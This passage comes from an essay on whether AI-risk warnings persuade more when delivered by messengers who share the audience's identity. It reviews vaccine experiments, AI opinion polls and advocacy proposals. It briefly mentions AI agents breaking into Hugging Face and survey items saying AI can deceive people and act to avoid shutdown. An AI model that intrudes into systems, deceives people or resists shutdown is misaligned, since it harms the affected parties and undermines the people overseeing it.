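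*Religious identity cues increase vaccination intentions and trust in medical experts* (Chu, Pink and Willer, 2021) came much closer to isolating identity, because it used the same man in both conditions. The participants were 1,765 unvaccinated American Christians who were at least moderately religious. Everyone saw a biography of Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health, watched him answer questions about the vaccines, and read a short essay about doctors' support for vaccination. For a randomly chosen group, the biography also said that Collins was a Christian, the video opened with him declaring his trust in Jesus, and the essay added statistics on how many medical experts are religious.

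On 100-point scales, the religious version raised participants' belief that Collins shared their values by 14.2 points and their trust in him by 8.4. Intention to get vaccinated rose by only 1.45 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 2.73, and willingness to encourage others rose by 1.69. The effects on trust and on both kinds of intention were larger among the more religious.

Collins had the same job in both versions, so status is not a confound. But some of the content changed, because the statistics told participants about many other doctors, and this might have mattered even if Collins had not mentioned his faith. Surprise is also harder to rule out than in the HPV experiment. The researchers wanted to contradict the assumption that medical experts are secular, so Christians may have paid more attention to Collins because he was unexpected as well as because he shared their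 faith.

In a statistical analysis, they attributed the effect on intentions to perceived shared values, but the estimated effect through shared values was 3.37 points, more than twice the total effect. Taken literally, this means something else in the religious version reduced intentions by nearly 2 points. More likely, people who were already inclined to get vaccinated also tended to see Collins as sharing their values, which would exaggerate the estimate.

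### Training messengers, or keeping their politics out of it

Ben Matthews, who co-founded a digital-marketing agency for nonprofits, proposed a version of this approach for AI in *Messages, frames and messengers* (2026). He modelled it on Climate Outreach, a British charity that divides the public into seven groups by their values, studies whom each group trusts, and gives away the results along with training. Matthews thinks AI safety lacks an organisation that does all of this. He couldn't find anyone training clinicians, scientists, and faith and professional voices to reach sceptical adults who aren't looking for information about AI.

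He acknowledges that he is an outsider to AI safety, and he expects shifts in opinion ranging from the low single digits to the low double digits, with less certain effects on policy. Readers of the proposal asked whether a lack of public engagement was really what held AI safety back, and whether the proposal relied too heavily on the comparison with climate change. The second question seems especially fair. His main evidence for Climate Outreach is that bodies from the UN's climate panel to local councils use its work, which shows that communicators find it helpful but not that it changed anyone's mind. The AI research he cites compared messages, so it doesn't show whether a nurse would be more persuasive than an engineer with the same message.

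Matthews's follow-up project, Common Signals, would survey around 2,000 American adults about which messages affect them and which messengers they trust. He sought up to $58,000 for the pilot, or $12,000 for a smaller version, and the funding page showed no bids. The survey could help identify candidate messengers, but the trust people report may be a poor guide to a messenger's influence, since Collins gained more than 8 points on trust but less than 2 on intention.

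Max Winga shares the same worry about outsiders but gives nearly the opposite advice. He is a former physicist who works on messaging at ControlAI, a British non-profit that wants a ban on superintelligence. In a post on the forum LessWrong, he imagined an AI expert who posts publicly in support of one side of a heated political dispute about a species of worm. The expert probably won't change many opinions about worms, but he will put off people on the other side who had been listening to him about AI. When he later approaches a politician from that side, the AI industry can cite the worm post as a sign that he belongs to the out-group instead of answering his warning. It can also use the post against other people who warn about AI.

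Matthews advises speakers to use the identities they share with an audience, while Winga advises them not to reveal the ones they don't share. A speaker can do both. For example, a Baptist ML researcher could talk about her faith at church and say nothing about immigration. But one of Winga's readers objected that audiences are very good at guessing an expert's politics, so staying silent doesn't make the expert seem neutral. The Collins experiment gives this objection some support, because learning Collins's religion raised perceived shared values by 14 points. This suggests that many Christians had assumed he was unlike them when he said nothing.

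Another reader pointed out that Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, had just named effective altruism as an enemy, which would make it hard to keep AI safety out of party politics. Winga replied that he had never been an effective altruist, that many of the experts he was addressing weren't either, and that the attack showed what happens when experts stray into politics. Staying out of politics is sensible advice for an individual speaker, but it does little to protect him if opponents place him in a group he never joined.

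### Missing expertise and suspicious recruitment

A pastor or nurse may be able to deliver a warning about AI but not answer challenges to it. If a parishioner asks why engineers can't just switch a dangerous system off, a pastor with a day's training may have no good answer, and a bad one could discredit the warning. Chu and colleagues raised the same concern about clergy and vaccines. They suggested looking for experts who already belong to the audience's group, and noted that 76% of American doctors report believing in God.

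This works only if such experts exist. Medicine is a huge profession, but there may be very few ML researchers who are Baptists, and even fewer who are union electricians. A campaign could instead have the pastor introduce an outside researcher and vouch for him. The researcher would supply the expertise and the pastor would make it easier for the audience to agree, though none of the three experiments tested that arrangement.

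A matched messenger may also look recruited. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that AI safety groups were approaching science educators and people who already post about AI, including the hosts of Veritasium, a YouTube channel with more than 20 million subscribers, and Catherine Goetze, who gives tips on TikTok about using AI. ControlAI told the newspaper that working with creators had expanded its reach. These creators may well believe what they say, but a follower who learns that a campaign approached them could reasonably wonder whose idea the warning was.

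Kahan and colleagues advised against the arrangement that had worked best in their own experiment because it could backfire. People know that campaigners have reasons to get trusted figures to deliver their arguments. If they suspect this has happened, they may conclude that the argument was weak to begin with, which the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig calls the "Orwell effect". In 2007 Rick Perry, the conservative governor of Texas, ordered HPV vaccination for schoolgirls, and observers thought his support might soften conservative opposition elsewhere. Then it emerged that Merck, which made the only approved vaccine, had contributed to his re-election campaign. The legislature passed a bill overturning the order, and Perry dropped his promise to veto it.

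Kahan's team preferred to encourage people with varied values to speak on both sides, provided they believed what they said. Organisers could do this openly, since they wouldn't be steering the public towards one answer. In the experiment, the gap between the two types of reader was 0.50 when readers were equally close to both professors, compared with 0.83 when each type heard its own professor confirm its leanings.

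This is a good answer to the charge of manipulation, but people who warn about AI may not like it. Such a debate about AI would also need a trusted Baptist who thinks the danger is exaggerated. The debate would make beliefs about AI depend less on group loyalty, and some listeners might end up less worried.

### When other groups overhear

A video of a pastor may reassure the congregation but annoy a secular listener who sees it online. Pink and colleagues found something similar with vaccines. Republicans who saw a Democratic endorsement of the vaccine were less willing to encourage others to get vaccinated, and had more negative attitudes towards the vaccine, than Republicans who saw no endorsement.

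Whether this ruins a public campaign depends on the sizes of the effects and the makeup of the audience. If a messenger raises concern among his own group and lowers it by the same amount among everyone else, he helps overall only when his group is more than half the audience. If the loss is half as large as the gain, his group needs to be more than a third. The ratio looks better in the party experiment, where Republicans' intentions rose 5.7% with an endorsement from their own side and fell roughly 1.3% with one from the other side. At that ratio, the messenger's group would need to be only about a fifth of the audience. But this assumes that Democrats would have reacted to Trump as Republicans did to Biden, which the experiment couldn't test because it included no Democrats.

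Public media make these proportions almost impossible to control. An organiser can choose which programme a speaker appears on, but other people decide which 20 seconds to share, and opponents will pick the clip most likely to irritate their own followers. Using a different speaker for each group doesn't solve the problem. If the pastor talks about human dignity and the union electrician about wages, a hostile journalist can quote them side by side and suggest that someone scripted both. Kahan and colleagues also thought it unrealistic to expect control over who says what in a public debate.

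A speaker in a private briefing usually knows exactly who is listening, so he can mention his church to one legislator and his military service to the next, if both are true, without a third person taking offence. A reader of *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat* recommended small, genuine signs of personality for such meetings, even a stain left by a toddler. The stain might look careless on television, but in a small office it could show another parent that the speaker has children too.

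Privacy also makes an in-group messenger less necessary. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that politicians and their staff liked having somewhere to ask "silly questions". In such a setting, a legislator can also agree with an outsider without being observed. ControlAI is an advocacy group describing its own meetings, however, and it concedes that parliamentarians are usually too polite to call an argument stupid. Even a legislator who is persuaded will eventually have to vote or speak in public, and may then want a messenger whom voters back home see as one of their own.

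### What a clean test would need

Several studies of opinion about AI resemble messenger experiments but change the words along with the speaker. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* tested quotations from technology executives, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and Pope Leo XIV, among others, on American voters. It reported that 60% agreed with the Pope and 44% with Hawley. But the Pope had asked developers to "cultivate moral discernment", while Hawley had said that AI works to undermine America. Many people would find the Pope's statement easier to accept, whoever made it.

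*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey that randomly assigned AI experts to read a passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy, or the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *WIRED* article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Each text made a different argument, so the survey can't separate the author's effect from the argument's. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded AI development among the audience at a Harvard talk and discussion rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it. The study covered only one event, so it can't show whether a different speaker giving the same talk would have had a different effect.

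A clean test would use the same warning throughout and change only what participants learn about the messenger. The Collins design is a good basis because a real ML researcher who belongs to the audience's group can deliver every warning without deceiving anyone. Each participant would read one of three randomly assigned biographies. One would mention the shared group, for example by saying that the researcher is a fellow Baptist. Another would leave it out, and the third would give an equally unexpected detail unrelated to any group, such as having sailed alone across the Atlantic. If the sailing detail makes the warning as persuasive as the shared group does, surprise is a better explanation than group membership.

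The researchers would then ask participants how much they see the speaker as one of their own and, separately, how much they trust him. Without the first question, a null result would be hard to interpret, because the biography might not have made the speaker seem like one of the group, in which case the study didn't test identity matching. If participants did see him as one of their own and their belief in the warning still didn't change, the result would seriously weaken the case for matching.

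The same test should include people from outside the group, to measure how they react when they overhear the message. It should also follow up after at least a month, preferably once participants have heard someone argue the other side. All three vaccination experiments measured people's answers in the same survey that showed them the messages, and those answers are a poor guide to whether people will still support a costly regulation next year.

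A rough calculation, assuming the same precision as the Collins experiment, suggests that such a test would need about 2,800 people across two conditions for an 80% chance of detecting another effect of 1.45 points. Adding a second audience of outsiders would double that number, and if a third of participants missed the follow-up, researchers would have to recruit about 8,500. Common Signals' 2,000 respondents, divided into groups by their values, would be far too few.

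## The view that evidence and events matter more than the messenger

Chu and colleagues found that Collins's faith barely raised Christians' vaccination intentions, which a sceptic could take as a sign that shared identity is hardly worth pursuing. A campaign that spends months looking for a Baptist ML researcher might do better to improve its arguments and point to events that people can check for themselves.

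If people judge the speaker because they can't check the claim, the speaker's identity should matter less when they can check it. When a stranger points out a mistake in a restaurant bill, diners can check the bill themselves, whatever the stranger's politics. Nobody has to trust Coxon to believe that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, because OpenAI's chief executive has acknowledged it. People who hold this view can accept that audiences notice who is speaking. They only need to show that an outsider persuades about as well as an insider who makes the same argument.

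### The same figures from a scientist and a journalist

The AI experiment that comes closest to testing this view is about electricity. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) registered their hypotheses in advance and randomly assigned 2,142 American adults to read either nothing or one of four short texts. The positive message said that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% alongside efficiency policies and low-carbon power. The negative message said that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Each message came in two versions, one citing scientists and the other citing the news.

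Participants then answered on scales from -100 to 100. The table gives the change relative to people who had read nothing, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Opinion measured | Text | Citing scientists | Citing the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is good for the environment | Positive | +20.4 (13.5 to 27.3) | +20.7 (13.7 to 27.6) |
| AI is good for the environment | Negative | -28.4 (-35.8 to -20.9) | -30.4 (-38.0 to -22.9) |
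| AI companies need stricter environmental rules | Positive | -2.5 (-8.9 to 3.9) | -6.0 (-12.4 to 0.5) |
| AI companies need stricter environmental rules | Negative | +7.6 (1.3 to 13.9) | +3.3 (-3.1 to 9.7) |
| Government should subsidise AI-run heating and cooling | Positive | +14.5 (7.9 to 21.1) | +16.4 (9.9 to 22.8) |
| Government should subsidise AI-run heating and cooling | Negative | -4.5 (-11.2 to 2.3) | -8.1 (-14.9 to -1.4) |

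Readers of the positive and negative texts differed by about 50 points on whether AI is good for the environment. Changing the source moved that answer by at most about 2 points. The negative text also lowered people's expectations of what AI will do for humanity by 10.5 points (4.1 to 16.9), although it was only about energy.

The source made this little difference even though participants trusted scientists far more. Before the experiment, the people in the control group rated their trust in information from scientists at 74 out of 100 and from news media at 47. If trust in the source decided how persuasive a text was, the scientists should have been well ahead. Brodeur and colleagues found a significant difference between the sources on only one of many outcomes, the appeal of an AI-enabled fridge, and chance alone could easily produce one such result. (A sentence in their discussion says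 that the source generally did matter, apparently because a "not" has gone missing.)

However, the estimates are not precise enough to rule out a modest effect. By a rough calculation, the difference between the two sources has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. The effect of Collins's faith on vaccination intentions would be about 3 points on this scale, which could easily go undetected. On environmental rules, the negative text had an effect of 7.6 points when it cited a scientist and 3.3 points when it cited the other source. That gap may well be noise too, but it does not show that the source makes no difference to support for regulation.

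The experiment also doesn't test shared identity. Most Americans are neither scientists nor journalists, and the texts gave no speaker's name, face, party or faith. The news version referred only to "a recent news article". Nobody asked participants whether they saw either source as one of their own. Brodeur and colleagues had planned to examine whether the results depended on people's trust in scientists and the news, which would have been a little closer to a test of shared identity, but left that for later work.

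The texts also did not deal with catastrophic risk. A reader can look up how much electricity Ireland uses but has no comparable way to check Hubinger's estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone. If people rely on the speaker when they can't check the claim, the messenger could matter more for a warning about extinction than for one about electricity bills.

### Arguments that a party leader opposes

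Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand (2023) tested whether partisans stop listening to a message once they know that their leader disagrees with it. *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* reports their survey experiment with 4,531 Americans, which covered 24 policy issues and used 48 messages containing arguments and evidence. The researchers varied whether participants read a message and whether they learned that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite position.

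The leaders did influence people, often more than the arguments did. But the arguments worked about as well on people who knew that their leader disagreed. Participants seemed to treat the argument and the leader's position as separate pieces of information and give some weight to each.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a warning raises Republicans' support for AI regulation by 4 points and the president's opposition lowers it by 6. If people add the two together, support among those who hear both falls by 2 points. If loyalty made them ignore the warning, it would fall by the full 6. The warning is therefore worth making, but a Republican who reads a good case for regulation and then hears Trump dismiss the danger could still end up less supportive than before.

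This is good evidence against the idea that partisans can't be persuaded by the other side's arguments. It is less useful for choosing a messenger, because the experiment varied what the leader thought and not who made the argument. A fellow Republican might have made the same argument more persuasively.

Chatbots can persuade people despite not being their neighbours or fellow churchgoers. In two preregistered experiments with 14,779 people, conversational AI models tried to change participants' attitudes and to get them to sign real petitions or give money to charity. The models raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points. This is a large effect for speakers with no group membership, though participants may have seen the chatbots as neutral rather than as members of an out-group.

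The details support the view less well. Providing information explained the chatbots' effects on attitudes, but the researchers found no evidence that it explained the effects on behaviour, and no correlation between the two effects. A listener may therefore accept a well-supported warning about AI from an outsider and still not act on it.

### Jobs, children and extinction

Two recent tests suggest that how people respond to warnings about AI depends heavily on the topic. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans about which of 18 messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by contacting a representative. The messages covered six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of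 four randomly selected messages.

Of the themes tested, jobs ranked first overall, children also did well, and existential risk ranked last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, but it ranked fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds, so the abstract's claim that it was the lowest "across all demographics" is too strong.

This method produces a ranking, so a person who picks a message about jobs over one about extinction may still care a good deal about extinction. Each theme had only three messages, so the wording of one can strongly affect the result. One message about an AI therapist who left the user unsure what was real lowered the ranking of the whole mental health theme. Extinction might have ranked higher with three different messages.

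Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, reached a similar result in March 2026 in a trial with 3,467 British adults. Its funding proposal on Manifund described showing different groups different harms from AI, then measuring what people intended to do and whether they took a real step such as signing a petition. On the trial's index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38, and extinction 14, the lowest score. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

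The two tests had similar results for extinction but different results for most other themes. Jobs ranked first in the United States but well behind the environment in Britain. The countries may differ, but the American test also had no environmental theme. The issues that concern people most may also differ from those they are most willing to act on. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) reported that Social Change Lab had found AI-enabled warfare to be the greatest concern, and inferred that it was the most likely to cause protest. But the environment ranked first on the index of willingness to act.

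Neither result shows that messengers are unimportant. Both tests varied the harm but not the speaker, so they can't show whether a warning about extinction would be more effective from a pastor than from an engineer. In the closest comparison, Trippenbach and colleagues found that plain statements of risk to jobs and children were more effective than appeals to what other people think. But being told that most people agree is a weak substitute for hearing the warning from a friend.

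The researchers don't dismiss the role of messengers. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research from the 1940s onwards showing that voters took their lead from influential people in their own communities. A Social Change Lab writer argued more directly in Waging Nonviolence (2025) that messengers matter. The writer noted that Geoffrey Hinton's fear for humanity had made the news and then dropped out of it, and said the movement needed "credible, passionate people" who could describe the threat in human terms.

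A low ranking also doesn't mean that warnings of extinction have no effect. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe without reducing their concern about present harms. The two message tests also took place before the Hugging Face break-in. Trippenbach and colleagues blamed the low score on loss of control feeling like science fiction, and a real attack by AI agents may have made it feel less so.

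### Events and the people who explain them

Internet search data gives some support to the view that events matter more than the messenger. In 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Few groups of messengers could be more expert. Yet Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low, and that searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when they rose as the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in ChatGPT.

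A search is only a sign of interest, and Trippenbach and colleagues concede that search figures fluctuate with the news. The comparison also involves messengers, because Raine's parents sued OpenAI. Other parents could easily see them as people like themselves, and would be less likely to see a Turing Award winner that way. Trippenbach and colleagues explain the reaction by how easily people could imagine such a death in their own family. That may be right, but imagining oneself in the parents' place is not very different from counting them as "us".

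Coxon's resignation offers a better comparison, because Coxon's post reached far more people than a similar one Mrinank Sharma wrote on leaving the same company seven months earlier. To most readers, both were unknown Anthropic researchers, so group identity can't easily explain the difference. The break-in, which happened between the two posts, may explain it. However, this comparison covers only two posts, which also differed in wording and in who shared them, and view counts don't show whether readers changed their minds.

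Opposition to data centres raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. The Contentious Politics of AI Network lists planning refusals in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Edinburgh, and farmers in Kentucky who wouldn't sell their land. Residents can see a building site and read an electricity bill, so they don't need an expert to tell them something is happening. But they probably hear about the planning meeting from a neighbour. Local disputes combine harm that residents can check themselves with in-group messengers, and nobody has separated the effects of the two.

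Events also need interpretation. People who agree that the agents broke into Hugging Face can still disagree about what it means. One listener may conclude that companies are losing control of their systems, and another that OpenAI ran a test badly and should fix it. To choose between these conclusions, most people will need someone to explain what the agents were doing and whether more capable ones would be harder to stop, so they will still have to decide whom to believe.

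### An evening at Harvard

At the Harvard event of March 2026, an outsider had time to make the whole argument. The speaker was Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has warned about AI for many years. He spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, followed by questions from the audience. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed surveys both before and after the event.

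In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 54 of the 89 respondents gave the same estimate of existential risk after the event as before, while 29 raised theirs and 6 lowered theirs. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose by 20 points, but this overstates the event's effect because people chose from broad ranges. Academics and non-academics did not differ significantly, though with only 25 academics the survey could easily have missed a difference.

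There was no control group, such as a second audience answering the same questions before and after an unrelated talk, to show how much estimates rise without the argument. Outside news is an unlikely explanation for the increase, since the surveys were only about an hour apart. More plausibly, some people gave the answer they thought the speaker wanted, even though the surveys were anonymous. Another 40 people took only the first survey, and if the unconvinced were more likely to leave, the increase is exaggerated.

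The bigger problem is that the people who came were already more concerned about AI than the public. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the 89 agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Soares had the most effect on people who knew little about the subject, but they were the least likely to come. Only 16 had heard little or nothing about it. The 15 who had heard a little raised their estimates by 12 points on average. Those who had heard a great deal raised theirs by 3, and none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs at all.

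### People who never start listening

Those missing newcomers are the basis of the best reply to this view. Identity may determine who listens at all, and an experiment that shows everyone the message, which researchers call forced exposure, can't detect that. Brodeur and colleagues paid participants 75 cents for completing the survey, then removed the fastest 5% in each group and anyone who couldn't say what the study had been about. Those are sensible steps for measuring how a text affects people who have read it. But outside the survey, people who distrust scientists can scroll past the message, and those are the people the study would need to count.

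Suppose a campaign invites 1,000 parishioners to watch a video about AI. If the invitation names their pastor as the speaker, 300 watch, and if it names an unknown researcher, 100 do. Either speaker raises concern by 6 points among those who watch. A forced-exposure experiment, in which everyone watches, would therefore find no difference between the messengers. But across all 1,000 people invited, the pastor raises average concern by 1.8 points and the researcher by 0.6. The figures are invented, but they show how a true finding about persuasion can mislead a campaign planner when the messenger also affects how many people watch.

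In *Changing Minds or Changing Channels?*, Kevin Arceneaux and Martin Johnson (2013) compared people who had to watch partisan cable TV shows with people who could switch to entertainment. The shows had less effect on average when viewers had a choice. This shows that choice matters, but not that people would choose AI warnings based on the speaker's group. Some might choose a stranger over the pastor they hear every week because the stranger sounds more interesting.

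Defenders of evidence and events answer that a dramatic event reaches people who would never accept an invitation, because every channel covers it. In the example, the researcher makes up his whole disadvantage if three times as many people come across his video. Coxon reached an audience that no parish could supply. But a campaign can't schedule a break-in or count on news of the next resignation to spread as far.

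Both sides could settle part of this by randomising the invitation instead of the message. Researchers would offer everyone the same video, with the same two speakers, and vary only whether the invitation names the pastor or the researcher. They would record who watches, then survey everyone invited, including those who ignored the invitation. The survey would be expensive because if only a tenth of the people watch, the average effect shrinks to a tenth, and detecting it takes about 100 times as many participants. Counting who presses play would be much cheaper, and it would show whether the pastor's name brings in people whom the researcher's name does not.

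## Whether the general public sees AI researchers as outsiders

People who already think of AI researchers as remote or self-interested are probably less likely to accept an invitation that names an ML researcher. Several recent American surveys give some idea of how the public sees AI researchers. Most asked about trust, which doesn't establish group membership, because people can trust someone they would never call "one of us". The closest question to group membership was about shared values.

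### AI scientists compared with other scientists

Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) asked that question in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, which compares Americans' views of AI science, climate science and science in general. Members of a national panel answered questions about climate science in November 2023 (1,538 people), and about AI and science in general in February 2024 (1,555) and February 2025 (1,716). The 13 items covered five dimensions: credibility, prudence, lack of bias, self-correction (whether the field catches its own mistakes) and benefit. Scores run from 1 to 5 on each item and higher is more favourable, so a low score on unintended consequences means people think the field causes them.

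| Item | AI, 2025 | Science in general, 2025 | Climate science, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Unbiased in their area | 2.79 | 3.24 | 3.31 |
| Benefit me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |
| Mistakes caught | 3.22 | 3.37 | 3.22 |

AI had the worst overall rating in both years, and it did not improve significantly between 2024 and 2025. Walter and colleagues attribute the low rating mainly to unintended consequences, on which AI got its lowest score. But AI was just as far behind science in general on shared values (0.52 points), and slightly further behind on personal benefit (0.54) and trustworthiness (0.59). People therefore seem to doubt the scientists as well as the technology. They doubt the scientists' competence less, since the gap there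 was only about a quarter of a point.

Americans leaned towards saying that AI scientists don't share their values (an average of 2.67, where the midpoint is 3), and leaned the other way for scientists in general. This is the best survey evidence that the public sees AI researchers as outsiders, but it isn't strong. Someone who distrusts AI scientists may rate them low on shared values for that reason alone, so the questions about trust and values may partly measure the same thing. AI scientists also scored about the same as scientists in general (2.70 and 2.75) on an item labelled "superior". That item presumably asks whether scientists look down on other people, and if so, people don't find AI scientists more arrogant than scientists in general.

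Political ideology made much less difference to views of AI scientists than to views of climate scientists or scientists in general. Liberals rated AI 0.28 points higher than conservatives did in 2025, compared with gaps of 0.85 for science in general and 1.32 for climate science. Relative to science in general, liberals marked AI down by 0.57 points more than conservatives did, so an AI researcher with a warning can't count on the goodwill that liberals usually show scientists. Dror Walter said in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* that AI had not become politicised, "at least not yet". His latest data came from February 2025, well before the political arguments over AI in 2026.

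### University researchers and chief executives

People trust AI researchers much more in surveys that say where the researchers work. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, reports a poll of 2,000 American adults, taken between 29 September and 5 October 2025, on whom they would trust most for guidance on AI safety. AI researchers at universities came first, followed by international bodies, AI researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists, while one in five respondents trusted no one.

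The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports 69% trust in AI researchers and international bodies. That figure combines three answers, so it doesn't show how many people chose researchers. The institute also has an interest in the result, because it relies heavily on researchers to make its case and published the poll in the same month as its call for a ban on developing superintelligence. The survey's description of superhuman AI cited what "many AI researchers believe", which could have made researchers look like the obvious people to ask.

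Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports a Morning Consult survey of 1,501 adults, conducted on 27–30 May 2026, on how far they trusted various groups to make decisions about AI. Independent scientists came first, with 54% trusting them "a lot" or "some", compared with 47% for the general public, 41% for state governments and 36% for Congress. Only 13% trusted the chief executives of AI companies "a lot", and 34% trusted them "not at all".

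The network is a forum for government, industry and other groups, and it presented the results at a gala whose sponsors included Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. Those companies would hardly have wanted a poll to show that people distrust AI chief executives, whereas the Future of Life Institute campaigns against what several of them are trying to build. Researchers outside the companies ranked well above company leaders in both polls, so the sponsors' interests probably don't explain the ranking.

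### How AI scientists can rate badly and still come first

These results may be compatible with those of Walter and colleagues. The phrase "AI scientist" gives no employer, so many people may picture someone who works at OpenAI or Google. "University researcher" and "independent scientist" both suggest someone with no product to sell, the second more explicitly. The polls may therefore overstate how favorably people would react to an actual researcher, who does not come with such a label and may, like Dawn Song, work for both a university and a company.

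An older survey gives a rough idea of how much a scientist's employer affects public trust. In early 2020, Calice, Bao and colleagues (2020, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*) asked 2,700 adults how far they trusted different institutions to keep society's best interest in mind as AI developed. About 23% trusted university scientists "mostly" or "very much", and 18% trusted industry scientists that much. The gap was in the expected direction but small. Only 9.5% trusted Facebook that much, so people didn't simply transfer their opinion of a technology company to scientists in industry. The gap between university and industry scientists may well be wider now, because the survey predates ChatGPT and few respondents would have had a clear idea of an AI company.

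A university researcher's independence also matters less to people who know little about AI. Bryson Gillette's survey included a 16-question quiz on what AI can already do, and the lowest-scoring 15% trusted company executives and engineers as much as they trusted researchers at universities and non-profits. The quiz favored people who had heard AI warnings, since some of the correct answers were that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down.

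The form of the question explains some of the difference too. Walter and colleagues asked people to rate AI scientists, while Bryson Gillette asked whom they trusted most. A group can be the most trusted with only a middling rating if people rate the alternatives lower. Results also depend on which answers count as trust. In the 2020 survey, fewer than a quarter of Americans trusted university scientists "mostly" or "very much", but 79% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans trusted them at least "somewhat".

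The low score for unintended consequences may be less of a problem for a researcher who warns about AI than for one who promotes it. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults, in which 69.5% at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology will "have unintended consequences that are harmful". Democrats (49%) and Republicans (47%) were almost equally likely to see AI as a serious risk to society.

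When a researcher warns that AI could go badly wrong, most of these people already half believe it. The warning may make them like him more than they like AI scientists in general, but they may also ask why he helped build AI. That question is harder to answer for someone still employed at a lab than for a professor who never worked at one.

A survey could distinguish between these explanations by giving the 13 items to three random groups, asking one about "AI scientists", another about "AI scientists at universities" and the last about "AI scientists at technology companies". If people picture company employees by default, the first and last groups should give similar answers.

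### Trusting people who aren't "us"

The 54% of respondents who trusted independent scientists to make decisions about AI did not necessarily see them as part of their own group. In the same poll, only 47% trusted the general public to make these decisions, the one group on the list to which nearly every respondent belongs.

The poll found something similar about doctors when it asked people whether they trusted AI or another source more. Doctors beat AI by 63% to 16%, and close friends and family did so by 61% to 16%. Patients trust their doctor because she has trained for years and has a duty to help them. They don't need to think of her as a friend, though they might still want a friend's opinion on whether to have an operation.

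An AI researcher could have the same standing as the doctor. People might believe him when he says that a model behaved dangerously in a test, since that is a technical matter. But whether the country should accept slower economic growth to reduce the danger is partly a question of values, and on that question people may prefer someone whose priorities they know. AI warnings usually combine a claim about the technology with a demand for policy, so people could believe a trusted outsider's claim and still reject the policy.

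Public attitudes toward scientists in general give some support for this. Mackey, Villanueva and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Public Engagement with Scientists*, combined three surveys of 7,066 adults in September and October 2025. About 69% agreed that science is society's best way of producing reliable knowledge, but only 34% agreed that scientists know best what is good for the public. Just over half (51%) thought scientists act in the public's best interests.

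Mackey and colleagues also asked people how they think scientists regard the public. Only 31% agreed that scientists "enjoy interacting with the general public", though some of the rest may have had no opinion. About 41% thought scientists value hearing public views that might change their minds about the ethics of their work, while 77% thought scientists want to correct people's misguided beliefs about science. Scientists come across as useful and fairly honest people who talk more than they listen, which is closer to a description of outsiders than anything in the trust polls. This impression isn't specific to AI, however, and a researcher who spent an hour answering questions at a town meeting might change it quickly.

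Distrust is an equally poor guide to how people respond to the warning itself. Among those who told Bryson Gillette that they were very concerned about AI's long-term effects, 30% trusted no one for guidance on AI safety, compared with one in five of the whole sample. A campaign that measured its success by trust in researchers would count these people as failures, although they may already want the regulation it is asking for.

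Some members of the public are comfortable with the AI industry. In the Morning Consult poll, among the 18% of adults who used AI several times a day, 44% trusted an AI chief executive more on regulation and 34% trusted their member of Congress more. The whole sample preferred their member of Congress by 34% to 26%, with 40% unsure. Heavy users may feel they have something in common with the people who make the product, or they may have already trusted technology companies before they used AI. The poll results don't show which explanation is right.

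None of this shows whether people see AI researchers as an out-group. Finding out would take a different kind of question, such as a version of Transue's that asks how close people feel to AI researchers, nurses and company executives. Until a pollster asks one, the shared-values item is the nearest substitute.

### Whether warners need to look like the public

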